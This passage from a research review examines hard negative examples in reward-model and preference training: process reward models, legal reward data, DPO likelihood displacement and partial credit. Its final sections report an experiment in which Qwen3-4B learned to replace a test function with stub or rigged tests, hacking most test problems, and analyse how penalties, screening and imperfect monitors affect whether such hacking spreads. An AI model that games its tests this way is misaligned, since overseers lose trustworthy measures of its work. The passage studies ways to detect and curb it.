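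| Actions the environment rejects | 225 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Actions from other tasks | 306 | 92.2% | 95.4% |
| One-word edits | 74 | 86.5% | 93.2% |

The contrastive loss made no difference on the easiest negatives and the largest difference on the hardest, as expected from the gradient. But the gap on one-word edits comes from only five of the 74 cases. The untrained model ranked the valid action first in 48.6 percent of these cases, compared with 59.5 percent for random scores, so some training was necessary.

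Banerjee also measured where the scorers ranked an expert's next action during unfamiliar tasks. The contrastive scorer ranked it first at 15.3 percent of steps, compared with 19.3 percent for the baseline, and the two scorers ranked it in the top ten almost equally often. The paper emphasises the gap between the scores of the expert's action and the best-scoring alternative, which was smaller for the contrastive scorer (2.4 points, compared with 4.0), but this is hard to interpret because the baseline's scores were more spread out in general. All the candidates were also valid actions, so the test measured how well the scorers could identify the best valid action, which neither had learned to do.

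### Steps that are right but too early

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Agrawal and colleagues found that one of the strongest for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, accepted 69.3 percent of the wrong steps in the PRMBench benchmark. They attribute this partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, a large public collection of labelled solutions, 73.1 percent of the steps are correct, but only 14.2 percent of the complete solutions are. A model can therefore do fairly well on this data by accepting most steps that look reasonable.

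The PRISM method trains on pairs of possible next steps for the same partial solution. Some pairs come from existing human labels. The rest use a later step from the same solution as the negative. For example, the final root of a quadratic equation may be correct, but it is not a valid next step if the simplification that leads to it is still missing.

Agrawal and colleagues considered and rejected other sources of negatives. Steps from unrelated problems are too easy, and artificial edits can introduce superficial marks. A later step avoids the most obvious marks because it has the same author and style as the correct one, but it may have others. Later steps are more likely to state a final answer or use a quantity that the solution has not yet introduced, and a model could learn to penalise those marks whether or not the step follows.

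The paper compares several versions of the training:

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Pairwise loss, labelled pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| The same, in order of difficulty | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Separate classification, with later steps added | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM (pairwise loss, later steps, order of difficulty) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

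Adding later steps to pairwise training reduced the rate of wrong acceptances by a further 13.5 points. Adding them to the training data of a model that classified each step separately left its rate only 2.3 points below the original. These steps seem to help mainly when the model compares them with the right next step. Their difficulty may not explain the whole effect, though, because adding them also increased the training data from 12,000 to 132,000 examples.

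PRISM also rejected three times as many correct steps as the original model. But it balanced accepting wrong steps against rejecting correct ones better at a range of thresholds, whereas OS-Shepherd's second stage only became stricter. The negatives could have caused some of the new rejections. Skilled solvers often skip routine steps, and a model trained to reject steps that come early might penalise them for it.

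Before training on pairs in order of difficulty, Agrawal and colleagues discard every pair in which the model scores the wrong step above the right one, because they consider such pairs too hard to learn from reliably. This probably removes some bad labels, but it also removes the pairs that the Bradley–Terry loss would weight above 0.5, including any in which the current model prefers an exploit to an honest solution.

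Theirs is the only one of these four studies that trains a policy against the improved reward model. The researchers used GRPO to train a small Qwen model, once with the original reward model and once with PRISM:

| Test | Original reward model | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2 | 42.5 |
| AMC | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| MATH-500 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| AIME | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Olympiad | 5.0 | 4.0 |

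The policy trained with PRISM did much better on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and slightly worse on two other tests. The comparison leaves out the policy's scores before training, so we can't tell how much either reward model helped. It also measures only whether final answers are correct, and a policy that learned to write steps PRISM overrates could still gain accuracy on easy problems.

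### Marks in legal preference data

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) ran into the problem of marks in practice in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They wanted a reward model that prefers legal answers supported by the supplied passages, or a refusal when the passages don't contain the answer. A fluent but unsupported answer is a hard negative here.

Four language models answered 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each answering every question with six different sets of passages. Half of the sets lacked the passage containing the answer. In those cases, the models correctly refused 95 percent of the time when the passages were unrelated to the question, but only about 74 percent of the time when they were on a related topic. A language model labelled the responses, which gave 1,220 preference pairs.

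Most of these pairs had an obvious mark, because refusals are short. Average lengths, in tokens, were:

| Type of pair | Pairs | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer preferred to a needless refusal | 610 | 94 | 11 |
| Refusal preferred to an unsupported answer | 347 | 12 | 104 |
| One answer preferred to another | 263 | 77 | 78 |

Franzone and colleagues scored responses by the probability a language model assigned to them. If the scorer adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, longer responses tend to get lower scores whatever they contain. Even if it averages them per token, a model can learn from most of these pairs by recognising the standard wording of a refusal.

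Training Ministral-8B on the original legal pairs raised its score on the legal test from 59.3 to 61.9 percent. After a copy of the same model replaced the short responses with longer ones, training on the new pairs gave a score of 81.8 percent.

That improvement may come partly from a new stylistic cue. The researchers rewrote the test pairs by the same procedure as the training pairs. In each rewritten pair, Ministral-8B had written one response and a different model the other, so the reward model could use Ministral-8B's style to help identify the right answer. The rewriting also changed what some pairs test, because it replaced rejected responses that were needless refusals with confident answers written to ignore the passages.

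Franzone and colleagues also compared DPO with supervised training on the same 2,540 pairs, of which 940 were legal and 1,600 came from ContextualJudgeBench, a general set of questions with supporting passages. Here DPO trains a scorer instead of an agent. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the reward computed from the model's own probabilities, so the same weighting applies. Supervised training taught the model to imitate the preferred responses without using the rejected ones.

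| Test | Before training | Supervised | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextualJudgeBench | 56.8% | 60.3% | 72.7% |
| Rewritten legal pairs | 56.4% | 58.3% | 91.7% |

The rejected responses, or at least the comparison with them, clearly mattered. But the experiment did not replace hard negatives with easy ones, so it cannot show whether their difficulty helped or whether any negatives would have worked as well. DPO also had an advantage because the test measured whether the preferred response scored higher than the rejected one. DPO trains for almost exactly that, whereas supervised training only makes the preferred response more probable.

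The 72.7 percent figure is more trustworthy than the 91.7 percent figure because it does not depend on rewritten test pairs, though its test and training pairs come from the same benchmark. The best evidence against a purely superficial improvement comes from 500 yes-or-no questions on US housing law. Before DPO, Ministral-8B chose "yes" almost every time. After DPO, it correctly answered 60.7 percent of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 74.2 percent of those whose answer was "no". Two Qwen models with similar training improved by less than 3 points on the same questions.

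The trained model still had trouble with honest near-misses. The researchers reviewed 40 remaining errors on ContextualJudgeBench, and in 55 percent of them the model preferred a shorter answer that left out part of what the question required. Only 38 of the 1,220 legal pairs tested completeness. The loss gives each unsolved pair a large weight, but a few dozen completeness pairs can still have little effect among hundreds of pairs about refusals.

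### Which results come from the hard negatives?

Each of these studies changes something besides the difficulty of the negatives:

| System | Runs compared | What differs between them |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Shepherd | Original and finished model | Training data, imitation of stronger judges and reinforcement learning |
| Contrastive scorer | Two scorers with the same negatives | The loss |
| PRISM | Pairwise training with and without later steps | The later steps, and 11 times as many examples |
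| Legal reward model | DPO and supervised training on the same pairs | The loss, and whether training uses the rejected responses |

PRISM comes closest to isolating the effect of hard negatives. A cleaner experiment would change only whether the rejected outputs were easy or hard, keeping the loss, the correct outputs and the number of pairs the same. It would also test the model on negatives from a different source, to check whether it relies on marks specific to the training source.

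### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough

Even that experiment would not show that a reward model can withstand a policy trained against it. In the two-feature example, the final weights were 2 for form and 4 for correctness. This model scores any correct output 4 points above any ordinary exploit, so its accuracy on held-out pairs is 100 percent.

Now suppose that form can take values up to 4, with higher values for better formatting, more comments and a more convincing summary. A plain correct output still scores 6, but a highly polished exploit scores 4 × 2 = 8. The held-out pairs could not reveal this because both outputs in each pair had a form value of 1. A policy can produce outputs with higher form values, and each increase raises its reward, so training will push it beyond the range that the test covered.

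Training on a pair containing the plain correct output and the polished exploit would help, since the pair's margin is −2 and its weight is 0.881. It would lower the model's weight on form and raise its weight on correctness. But the developer has to find the polished exploit first, and a filter like PRISM's would then discard the pair because the model scores the exploit higher. The developer could find such outputs by training a policy against the reward model and collecting its exploits for another round of training.

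Selecting among finished attempts puts only mild pressure on a reward model. PRISM did better than the original model at choosing among sampled solutions and at guiding a search step by step, but the policy stayed fixed in both cases. It also stayed fixed when Wang, Hu and colleagues validated Plan-RewardBench by choosing among four attempts. Reinforcement learning gives a policy many more opportunities to exploit the reward model's errors, and each success makes the next one more likely. Sun and colleagues estimate that even a modest training run would call OS-Shepherd 51,200 times, at a cost of about $68, but they did not train an agent against the judge to see which failures the agent would learn to pass off as successes.

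## What does the agent learn when it is trained on them directly?

A developer can also train the agent directly on hard negatives, without a reward model. The agent then becomes less likely to produce the rejected output and more likely to produce something else. That is often the correct answer, but it can also be an output that appears in neither half of the training pair.

### How DPO treats the rejected output

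DPO is the most common way to do this, and the one that Jung and colleagues used with near-misses. Let Δ⁺ be the change in the log-probability of the preferred output since training began, and Δ⁻ the same change for the rejected output:

Δ⁺ = log πθ(y⁺|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)

Δ⁻ = log πθ(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁻|x)

Here x is the task, πθ is the policy in training and π_ref is the fixed reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before training. The loss on the pair is

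L = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

The DPO loss is again the Bradley–Terry loss, with β times the change in log-probability as the reward. The margin is m = β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻), where Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are the changes for the preferred and rejected outputs. Both changes are zero at first, so every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, whereas a reward model may already score some pairs correctly by a wide margin when its training starts.

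The setting β controls how far the policy moves before training slows down. Suppose the correct output has become twice as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable. With β at 0.1, the margin is 0.30 and the pair's weight is still 0.43. With β at 5, the margin is 15 and the pair has almost no weight.

The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. DPO compares the log-probabilities of two outputs, so if they start with the same tokens, those terms cancel and training changes only what comes after the outputs diverge. In the leap-year task, the near-miss and the correct function both start with `return year % 4 == 0`, but the near-miss stops there and the correct function continues with `and`. Training on this pair makes the agent less likely to stop at that point and more likely to add the century rule.

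The hard-coded function diverges earlier, after `return year`. DPO lowers the probability of continuing with `in (2000, 2024)`, but the loss contains no information about why that continuation is bad. The agent could also write the exploit as `return {2000: True, 2024: True}.get(year, False)`, which becomes less probable only if the model represents it as similar to the first version.

### Wrong answers that parse and wrong answers that do not

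The closest comparison between negative examples that pass a format check and ones that fail it comes from mathematics. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on 16,254 problems. A program gave each answer a reward of 1 if correct, 0.1 if wrong but parseable, and 0 if unparseable.

They did not use DPO for this comparison. Their loss gives each answer its own target probability:

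loss = [log(πθ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r/β + log Z]²

Here r is the answer's reward, β is 0.2, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over 24 answers that the starting model gave to the same problem. The loss is zero when the answer's probability equals its starting probability times exp(r/β)/Z. The value of exp(r/β) is about 148 for a correct answer, 1.65 for a parseable wrong answer and 1 for an unparseable one. If half of the 24 answers were correct and half unparseable, Z would be about 75. Training would then push the probability of a correct answer toward twice its starting value, that of a parseable wrong answer toward 1/45 of its starting value, and that of an unparseable one toward 1/75.

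Every run used the model's own answers and two correct answers per problem from a larger model. The researchers added one wrong answer per problem from the larger model and varied its type. They tested each trained model on 842 problems from four benchmarks, with 32 answers per problem. In the table, avg@32 is the average share of correct answers, and pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

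| Wrong answer added | avg@32 | Change | pass@32 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | | 66.69 | |
| Unparseable | 43.19 | +0.03 | 66.59 | −0.10 |
| Parseable | 44.80 | +1.64 | 68.91 | +2.22 |
| Clearly invalid reasoning | 42.64 | −0.52 | 62.66 | −4.03 |
| Nearly correct | 45.18 | +2.02 | 70.61 | +3.92 |

The last two rows come from a separate manual sort. Nearly correct answers had a largely valid derivation with one local error, and clearly invalid ones had unsupported or incoherent reasoning. Parseable answers and nearly correct ones helped, unparseable ones made almost no difference, and clearly invalid ones hurt.

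These results support the use of hard negatives, but the answers in the second and third rows differed in reward as well as parseability. The parseable answers received a higher reward, which made their target probability 1.65 times as high relative to where they started. A run that gave both kinds of answer a reward of 0 would remove this difference.

The model also trained on 24 of its own answers per problem, and many more of these were unparseable than parseable but wrong. The paper's counts imply that about 47 percent of the starting model's answers (about 11 of 24) were unparseable and 13 percent (about 3 of 24) were parseable but wrong. One more unparseable answer may therefore have added little that was new.

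The quality of the reasoning probably explains only a small part of the difference. In Cheng and colleagues' usual mixture of wrong answers, 40 percent of the parseable answers were nearly correct, compared with 32 percent of the unparseable ones. If these shares also held in the experiment, better reasoning would account for about 0.2 of the 1.6 points between the two rows.

The sizes of the gains are less certain than their order. The usual mixture raised avg@32 by 1.40 points, more than the 0.4 to 0.7 points expected from averaging the separate results in proportion to the mixture. The variety in the mixture may help, or the results may be noisier than they appear. Each row in the table comes from one training run.

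The paper reports surprisingly little variation between runs in its main experiments. The AIME25 benchmark score is based on 960 answers to 30 problems, so one answer is worth 0.10 points. The reported standard deviation across five runs is 0.05 or 0.06 points, which is less than one answer, and sampled answers would normally vary more than that.

Adding more wrong answers did not always raise the score. With the two correct answers kept fixed, avg@32 was 43.16 with no added wrong answer, 44.56 with one and 44.11 with two. With the total fixed at three answers from the larger model, avg@32 was 42.50 when all three were wrong and 43.46 when all three were correct.

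The choice of loss also seems to matter. A model that Cheng and colleagues trained with DPO on the larger model's correct and incorrect answers scored 37.03, compared with 36.82 for one that only imitated the correct answers. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the scores were 61.87 and 61.53. DPO therefore gained only 0.2 to 0.3 points from the wrong answers.

All of these scores measure mathematical skill. The experiment did not include an exploit, so it cannot show whether parseable negatives reduce reward hacking. The skill did not carry over to programming. After training with the full method, scores on a coding benchmark were 0.17 points lower for the smaller model and 0.04 lower for the larger one.

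### When easier or random negatives work

In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) got good results from negatives that should have been easy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums of 6 to 10 numbers, each 6 to 10 digits long, and chose sums that the model got right at most a quarter of the time. The model judged its own answers by comparing them two at a time. They then paired the correct answer that won the most comparisons with the wrong answer that won the fewest, and tested this against random pairs of correct and wrong answers.

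| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 51.5% |
| Imitating correct answers | 30.2% | 73.0% |
| DPO with random pairs | 29.6% | 60.5% |
| DPO with judge-selected pairs | 34.9% | 62.0% |

Here pass@1 is the average chance that one answer is correct, and pass@8 is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among eight. With the judge-selected pairs, pass@1 also kept rising until three quarters of the way through training, while random pairs stopped helping after the halfway point.

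If the judge correctly identified the least convincing wrong answers, this is evidence against choosing the hardest negatives. But its choices also changed which correct answers were in the pairs, and that may explain the gain. In a related method from the same paper, imitating only the correct answer the judge ranked highest gave a pass@1 within about 1 point of the best result from also ranking the other answers. The judge was also weak, since its rankings on easier sums had an average correlation of only 0.15 with those of a much larger model.

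With the random pairs, the DPO margin between preferred and rejected answers kept growing after accuracy had levelled off, so a growing margin is not a reliable sign of progress. Both DPO runs also had a much lower pass@8 than imitation, meaning they solved fewer questions at least once in eight attempts.

Clearly invalid negatives harmed the model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, but the least convincing negatives did no visible harm in Hiss and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that Hiss and colleagues used the model's own mistakes, while Cheng and colleagues added wrong answers from a larger model. Lowering the probability of a mistake matters more if the model makes that mistake.

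The value of random negatives may also depend on the model. In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) trained three models on questions from medical licensing exams. For DPO, they paired the correct option with one of the three wrong options, chosen at random. The models wrote out their answers, so the researchers measured both exact matches with the correct text and token F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

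| Model | Exact match before training | Exact match after imitation | Exact match after DPO | Token F1 after imitation | Token F1 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 56.0% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 14.5% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 77.5% | 63.0% | 13.4% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5% | 57.0% | 64.0% | 12.4% | 11.3% |

DPO did worse than imitation on the two models that started with higher scores, and better on the weakest, Llama. Tanna and Jindal conclude that a random negative is more useful to a model that is initially less certain. That is only a hypothesis, since they tested three models with one DPO run each. Llama's improvement also disappears on token F1, the paper's main metric.

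The wrong options were also less random than the description suggests. Each was an answer choice for the same exam question, so it had the right form and was probably written to tempt students. The study did not test pairs with deliberately chosen near-misses, so it cannot show whether those would have worked better.

DPO's training loss dropped suddenly on the two stronger models, which the paper describes as a sign of early reward hacking. Memorizing the pairs could also cause this drop, and the researchers did not look for any particular exploit.

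### When both probabilities fall

DPO's loss falls as Δ⁺ − Δ⁻ grows, even if the correct output becomes less probable. If the correct output becomes half as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss still falls, and the lost probability must go to other outputs.

This is most likely when the model represents the two outputs as nearly the same. For example, a near-miss for the leap-year task might contain the full calendar rule but add `and year % 4000 != 0`, an exception that the Gregorian calendar does not have, and so fail a hidden test for the year 4000. Suppose a very simple policy can write only this function, the correct one or the hard-coded one. It has a single adjustable weight, w, and the probability that it writes a given function is proportional to exp(w × the number of `%` operations in that function).

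| Output | `%` operations | Probability at w = 0 | Probability at w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 33.3% | 4.7% |
| Near-miss (rejected) | 4 | 33.3% | 1.7% |
| Hard-coded | 0 | 33.3% | 93.6% |

The near-miss has one more `%` than the correct function, so DPO can make the policy prefer the correct function only by lowering w. When w is −1, the correct function is 2.7 times as probable as the near-miss, as intended, but the policy now hard-codes the answer 94 percent of the time, even though this exploit did not appear in the training pair.

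The effect also occurs in real models, although they have billions of weights and can usually find a better way to separate the two functions. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In their simplest example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" much more probable. They also found that training a model to prefer refusals to harmful answers could make it refuse less often. Leaving out the pairs whose outputs the model represented most similarly reduced the problem.

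That remedy is awkward for a developer who wants hard negatives, because it removes pairs with the very property that makes them hard. The developer can instead keep the pairs and add a loss term that rewards imitating the correct output. This makes it harder to reduce the loss by making both outputs less probable.

An experiment by Hiss and colleagues suggests how important an imitation term can be. Their method trained the model to imitate the best answer and penalized it whenever it gave a worse answer a higher probability than a better one. With both parts, pass@1 on the long sums was 39.8 percent and pass@8 was 77.5 percent. Without imitation, pass@1 fell to 6.7 percent, below the untrained model's 10.6 percent, and pass@8 fell to 28.0 percent. When the ranking penalty is used alone, a model can satisfy it by making good answers less probable, as long as it makes worse ones even less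 probable.

Hiss and colleagues' DPO results fit the same explanation. In another experiment, they paired two correct answers to easier sums and trained the model to prefer the one its own judgements favoured. Pass@1 was 5.1 percent with β at 0.1, a common setting, and 13.6 percent with β at 5, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They attribute the need for a high β to noisy preferences, which is also plausible. They report only the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, but the separate probabilities would help distinguish the two explanations.

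Cheng and colleagues' loss avoids the problem differently. The average Z cannot exceed 148, the value for a correct answer, so the target for a correct answer is never below its starting probability. An update for another answer can still lower a correct answer's probability through shared weights, but the loss then pushes it back up. Cheng and colleagues' good results with nearly correct negatives may depend on this, and DPO on the same negatives might not do as well.

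### Should a well-formed failure earn partial credit?

Each of these methods trains the model to avoid wrong answers. Reinforcement learning can also give a well-formed failure a small reward. This helps on hard tasks, where every rollout in a group might otherwise earn 0. But partial credit reinforces any failure that scores above the group's average.

On some problems, Cheng and colleagues' reward of 0.1 for a parseable wrong answer would make such answers more common, even though they were supposed to be negative examples. If all 24 of the starting model's answers to a problem were unparseable, Z would be 1, and the target probability of a parseable wrong answer would be 1.65 times its starting probability. A single correct answer among the 24 would raise Z to about 7 and reduce the target to less than a quarter of the starting probability. The model had at most one correct answer on 37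 percent of the problems.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, compared partial credit for all answers with credit for correct ones only. They trained models to answer questions from documents totalling up to 128,000 tokens. Each question required the model to connect eight people, places or other entities in turn. A response that reached the right answer earned 0.7, plus up to 0.3 for naming the entities along the way. In one version, wrong answers could also earn the 0.3. The average scores on five benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model were:

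| Reward in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 53.3 |
| Correct final answer only | 53.7 |
| Credit for entities in all answers | 57.1 |
| Credit for entities in correct answers only | 59.0 |

Giving credit to wrong answers lowered the average from 59.0 to 57.1, which was still 3.4 points higher than the average with no credit for entities. The drop therefore does not mean partial credit is harmful in itself.

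Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to reward hacking, since a model could get credit by listing names from the documents without working out how they are connected. Their training curves do not clearly support this. If the model had learned to list names, its score for naming the right entities should have been higher when wrong answers also earned credit, but it was lower throughout training. The total reward was higher, but that could be because wrong answers now earned some credit. Another possible explanation for the drop is that credit for wrong answers made the correct final answer matter less. Each model was run only once on three of the five benchmarks, so small differences are uncertain.

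The medical study gives a clearer reason to be careful about rewarding a response for containing the right elements. Besides DPO, Tanna and Jindal trained Phi-3-mini with GRPO, rewarding each response for the medical concepts it shared with the correct answer. They point out that a response could name every right concept in a nonsensical order and still score well. With this reward and a small penalty for repetition, the model reached 59.2 percent exact matches, compared with 68.0 percent from imitation. Adding a language model as judge raised the result to 70.0 percent.

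Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, use partial credit with more safeguards. Their models write formal specifications in Lean, which state what a program's output must satisfy for every valid input. The starting models met all the requirements in only 10 to 19 percent of attempts, so a pass-or-fail reward would often have given every rollout in a group a zero. The researchers instead checked each output in stages, and gave it a reward that depended on the first stage it failed:

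| First failed stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Required format | 0 |
| Compilation | 0.1 |
| Running the tests | 0.2 |
| Matching the supplied tests | 0.1 |
| Not merely restating a solution | 0.1 |
| Overall quality | 0.4 |
| None | 1 |

The reward does not always rise as an output passes more checks. A specification that compiles but fails its tests earns 0.2, while one that passes them by restating a program's steps, without defining what a correct output is, earns only 0.1. The researchers call this second kind tautological, and it is easy to write once the model has a solution.

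They chose a reward of 0.1 for tautological specifications by recalculating the advantages of rollouts from training. Suppose a group of four contains a specification that does not compile, two that fail their tests and one that is tautological. If the tautological specification earned 0.3, the group's mean reward would be 0.2 and its advantage would be +0.1. If it earned 0.1, the mean would be 0.15 and its advantage would be −0.05. In the recorded rollouts, tautological specifications had a negative average advantage at 0.1 whether or not other rollouts in the group succeeded. At 0.3, their average advantage became positive in groups where no other rollout succeeded.

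Other rules block particular shortcuts. Copying test cases into the program or treating the test inputs as special cases earns 0. A test counts towards the required number only if it uses something the model defined, which excludes tests that pass whatever the model writes. Returning a failed output unchanged when the task is to repair it also earns 0.

Partial credit temporarily encouraged one kind of inferior output, correct but slow programs, which earned 0.5. At one point, 67 percent of the larger model's correct programs were slow. As fast programs became more common, they raised the average reward in each group, and slow programs fell below it. By the end, only 0.4 percent of the larger model's correct programs were slow. The smaller model found fewer fast solutions, and 30 percent of its correct programs were still slow. Partial credit may therefore stop reinforcing inferior output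 once a model learns to solve the task, but keep reinforcing it in a model that doesn't.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of successful specifications from 10.1 to 58.6 percent for the smaller model and from 18.7 to 65.7 percent for the larger one. These gains come from the whole training stage, including practice at repairing failures, so they do not measure the effect of partial credit alone. Between 37 and 47 percent of the specification groups contained no successful rollout, but the staged reward gave the models more to learn from because rewards still differed between rollouts in more than 86 percent of those groups.

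Both papers suggest that partial credit is safest when it rewards progress that is hard to fake. An agent can easily name an entity even if its reasoning is wrong. It can also easily write an irrelevant specification that compiles, so *AUXSPEC* gives little credit for compiling and checks the meaning separately.

### Can a forbidden example teach the exploit?

A negative example has to contain the behaviour the model should avoid, so the model could learn a new exploit from it. The risk depends on how the example is used in training.

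Imitation is the riskiest route. Minimizing its loss, −log πθ(y|x), makes every token of the target text more probable, even if the text is labeled as a bad example. Cheng and colleagues note that developers usually filter out wrong answers before this kind of training. Suppose a developer instead includes a guide that warns programmers never to write `return year in (2000, 2024)`. Training on the guide makes that line more probable after a warning. The loss does not determine whether the model will also write the line more often in ordinary coding tasks or learn to follow the warning.

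DPO directly lowers the probability of the exploit, but this may be wasted if the model would never have used it. Suppose training makes an exploit a thousand times less probable. With β at 0.1, this adds 0.69 to the margin and improves the loss equally whether the exploit's probability falls from 10 percent to 0.01 percent or from one in a billion to one in a trillion. Only the first drop makes a practical difference to the agent's behaviour, but in the second case the update still changes weights that affect other outputs. Exploits from the current policy are therefore better negatives than a list of every exploit the developer can think of.

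A third option is to put the failure in the prompt and train the model to correct it. In *AUXSPEC*, 40 percent of each training batch was the model's own failed outputs, with the compiler's messages or a judge's comments. Training rewarded the repaired version, so it did not directly make the failed one more likely. The comments can also explain what was wrong, which is information a preference pair lacks.

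Accuracy scores can't show whether any of these methods teaches an exploit. A developer would have to give the trained model tasks where the exploit works and count how often the model uses it. Comparing that rate with the rate for a second model, trained on the same warnings without the details of the exploit, would show whether those details changed the rate.

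## Does training against known exploits reduce reward hacking?

Training against known exploits can reduce reward hacking sharply when the developer can detect most of them. In one experiment, a small model trained on coding problems with a loophole cheated on 79 percent of test problems. When the trainers penalized every exploit, it cheated on almost none. But a penalty both removes the reward for cheating and pushes the model away from cheating. Exploits are useful as negative examples only if that push adds something beyond withholding the reward.

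### Four ways to treat an exploit

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for one task. Two are correct, two are exploits that the tests accept, and four are plain failures. A correct rollout earns 1 and a plain failure earns 0. A developer who can recognize the exploits has several options, which lead to these advantages:

| Treatment of exploits | Mean reward | Correct | Exploit | Plain failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
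| Reward them (1) | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Score them as failures (0) | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Penalize them (−1) | 0.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Screen them out | 0.33 | +0.67 | No update | −0.33 |

Screening removes the exploits before the trainer computes the mean, so they have no effect on the update. This makes screening the control for the other treatments. If it prevents hacking as well as a penalty does, withholding the reward is enough, but if the penalty prevents more hacking, the exploits help as negative examples.

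Scoring exploits as failures already discourages them, because correct rollouts raise the mean reward above the exploits' score. Scoring exploits −1 makes this effect four times as strong and also teaches the policy that an honest failure is better than an exploit.

The same arithmetic indicates how good a monitor has to be, a monitor being any program or model that flags exploits during training. Suppose it catches a share c of the exploits, and the trainer subtracts a penalty P from the reward of 1 that each caught exploit would have earned. Exploits then earn 1 − cP on average, and their average advantage in the group of eight is

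(1 − cP) − (2 + 2(1 − cP))/8 = 0.75(1 − cP) − 0.25

This is negative only if cP is greater than 2/3. With P = 1, which reduces the reward for a caught exploit to 0, the monitor has to catch more than two thirds of exploits. With P = 2, which reduces it to −1, the monitor has to catch more than one third. On a harder task where no rollout is correct, cP has to be greater than 1. A penalty of 1 then cannot discourage exploits on average, however good the monitor is, and a penalty of 2 works only if the monitor catches more than half.

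Under screening, a missed exploit keeps its full reward, so its advantage is never negative. Screening can discourage exploits only indirectly, by making correct solutions more common. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which also matter.

### A planted loophole

In December 2025, researchers directly compared penalties with screening in an open-source experiment. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. In each prompt, they told the model that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, but not that it could replace this function by writing its own.

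A response counted as a hack if its code passed only the model's own version of the tests. These responses are hard negatives that use an exploit. Some of the model's replacement test functions returned immediately, some printed results without checking them, and others contained wrong test cases written to fit the model's wrong solution.

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of responses. It discovered the loophole in every training run, usually within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79 percent of its responses to test problems were hacks. In another 14 percent, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function. The test prompts used various names for the function, so the model had not just memorized the name `run_tests`.

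The researchers then repeated the training with either a penalty or screening, using five monitors and three runs for each combination. The first monitor ran the full set of tests, so its labels were exact. The second and third were copies of it with some labels flipped, which reduced their accuracy to 90 and 70 percent. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the fifth was Claude Haiku 4.5 acting as a judge.

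With the exact monitor, both treatments nearly eliminated hacking. The rate after training was about 0 percent with the penalty and 0.9 percent with screening. Both treated models also solved more problems than a model trained without any loophole. The researchers could not explain this, but suggested that the model trained without a loophole might have been trying similar tricks that had no effect.

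Most of the reduction therefore came from withholding the reward. The small remaining difference may come from correct solutions that also replaced the test function. The monitor did not flag these, so they kept their reward under both treatments. With screening, replacing the function became more common during training, even though every successful hack had been removed from the updates. The penalty mostly prevented this increase, which suggests that the model did learn something from the exploits as negative examples.

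The penalty was also fairly mild. The researchers set it equal to the reward for a correct solution, so a caught exploit received about the same score as an honest failure. In the group of eight, this corresponds to an advantage of −0.25 rather than −1. The experiment did not test whether a harsher penalty would have worked better.

### Missed exploits and false alarms

The two treatments differed more when the monitor made mistakes. The hacking rate after training exceeded 20 percent in four of the 15 screening runs and one of the 15 penalty runs. This fits the arithmetic, but with so few runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three even if the treatments were equally good.

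The penalty run that failed used the monitor with 90 percent accuracy. A few exploits that the monitor missed kept their full reward, which raised the average reward for exploits above the average for all rollouts, and hacking then spread. Correct solutions were rare on these problems, so the formula would predict that hacking could still spread even with a monitor that caught nine exploits in ten. The average hacking rate over the three runs was 15 percent.

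The probe was less accurate than the randomly flipped labels but worked better as a penalty. It was right about only 80 percent of rollouts during training, yet each of its penalty runs contained at most three hacks. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected early signs of hacking. Another possible reason is that random label flips occasionally give every kind of exploit a full reward, whereas a probe is more likely to treat similar exploits alike. With screening instead of a penalty, the model learned to hack in one of the probe's three runs.

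Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85 to 95 percent of the hacks, so most of its mistakes must have been false alarms. Using its judgments as the basis for a penalty still protected against hacking, but using them as a filter failed in two of three runs.

False alarms made the model worse at programming. With both penalties and screening, the model solved fewer problems when the monitor was less accurate, and the loss was about 2.3 points larger with penalties. Screening only discards a wrongly flagged rollout. A penalty gives an honest failure a score of about −1, which is lower than the score of a caught exploit, so training pushes the model away from whatever that code contained.

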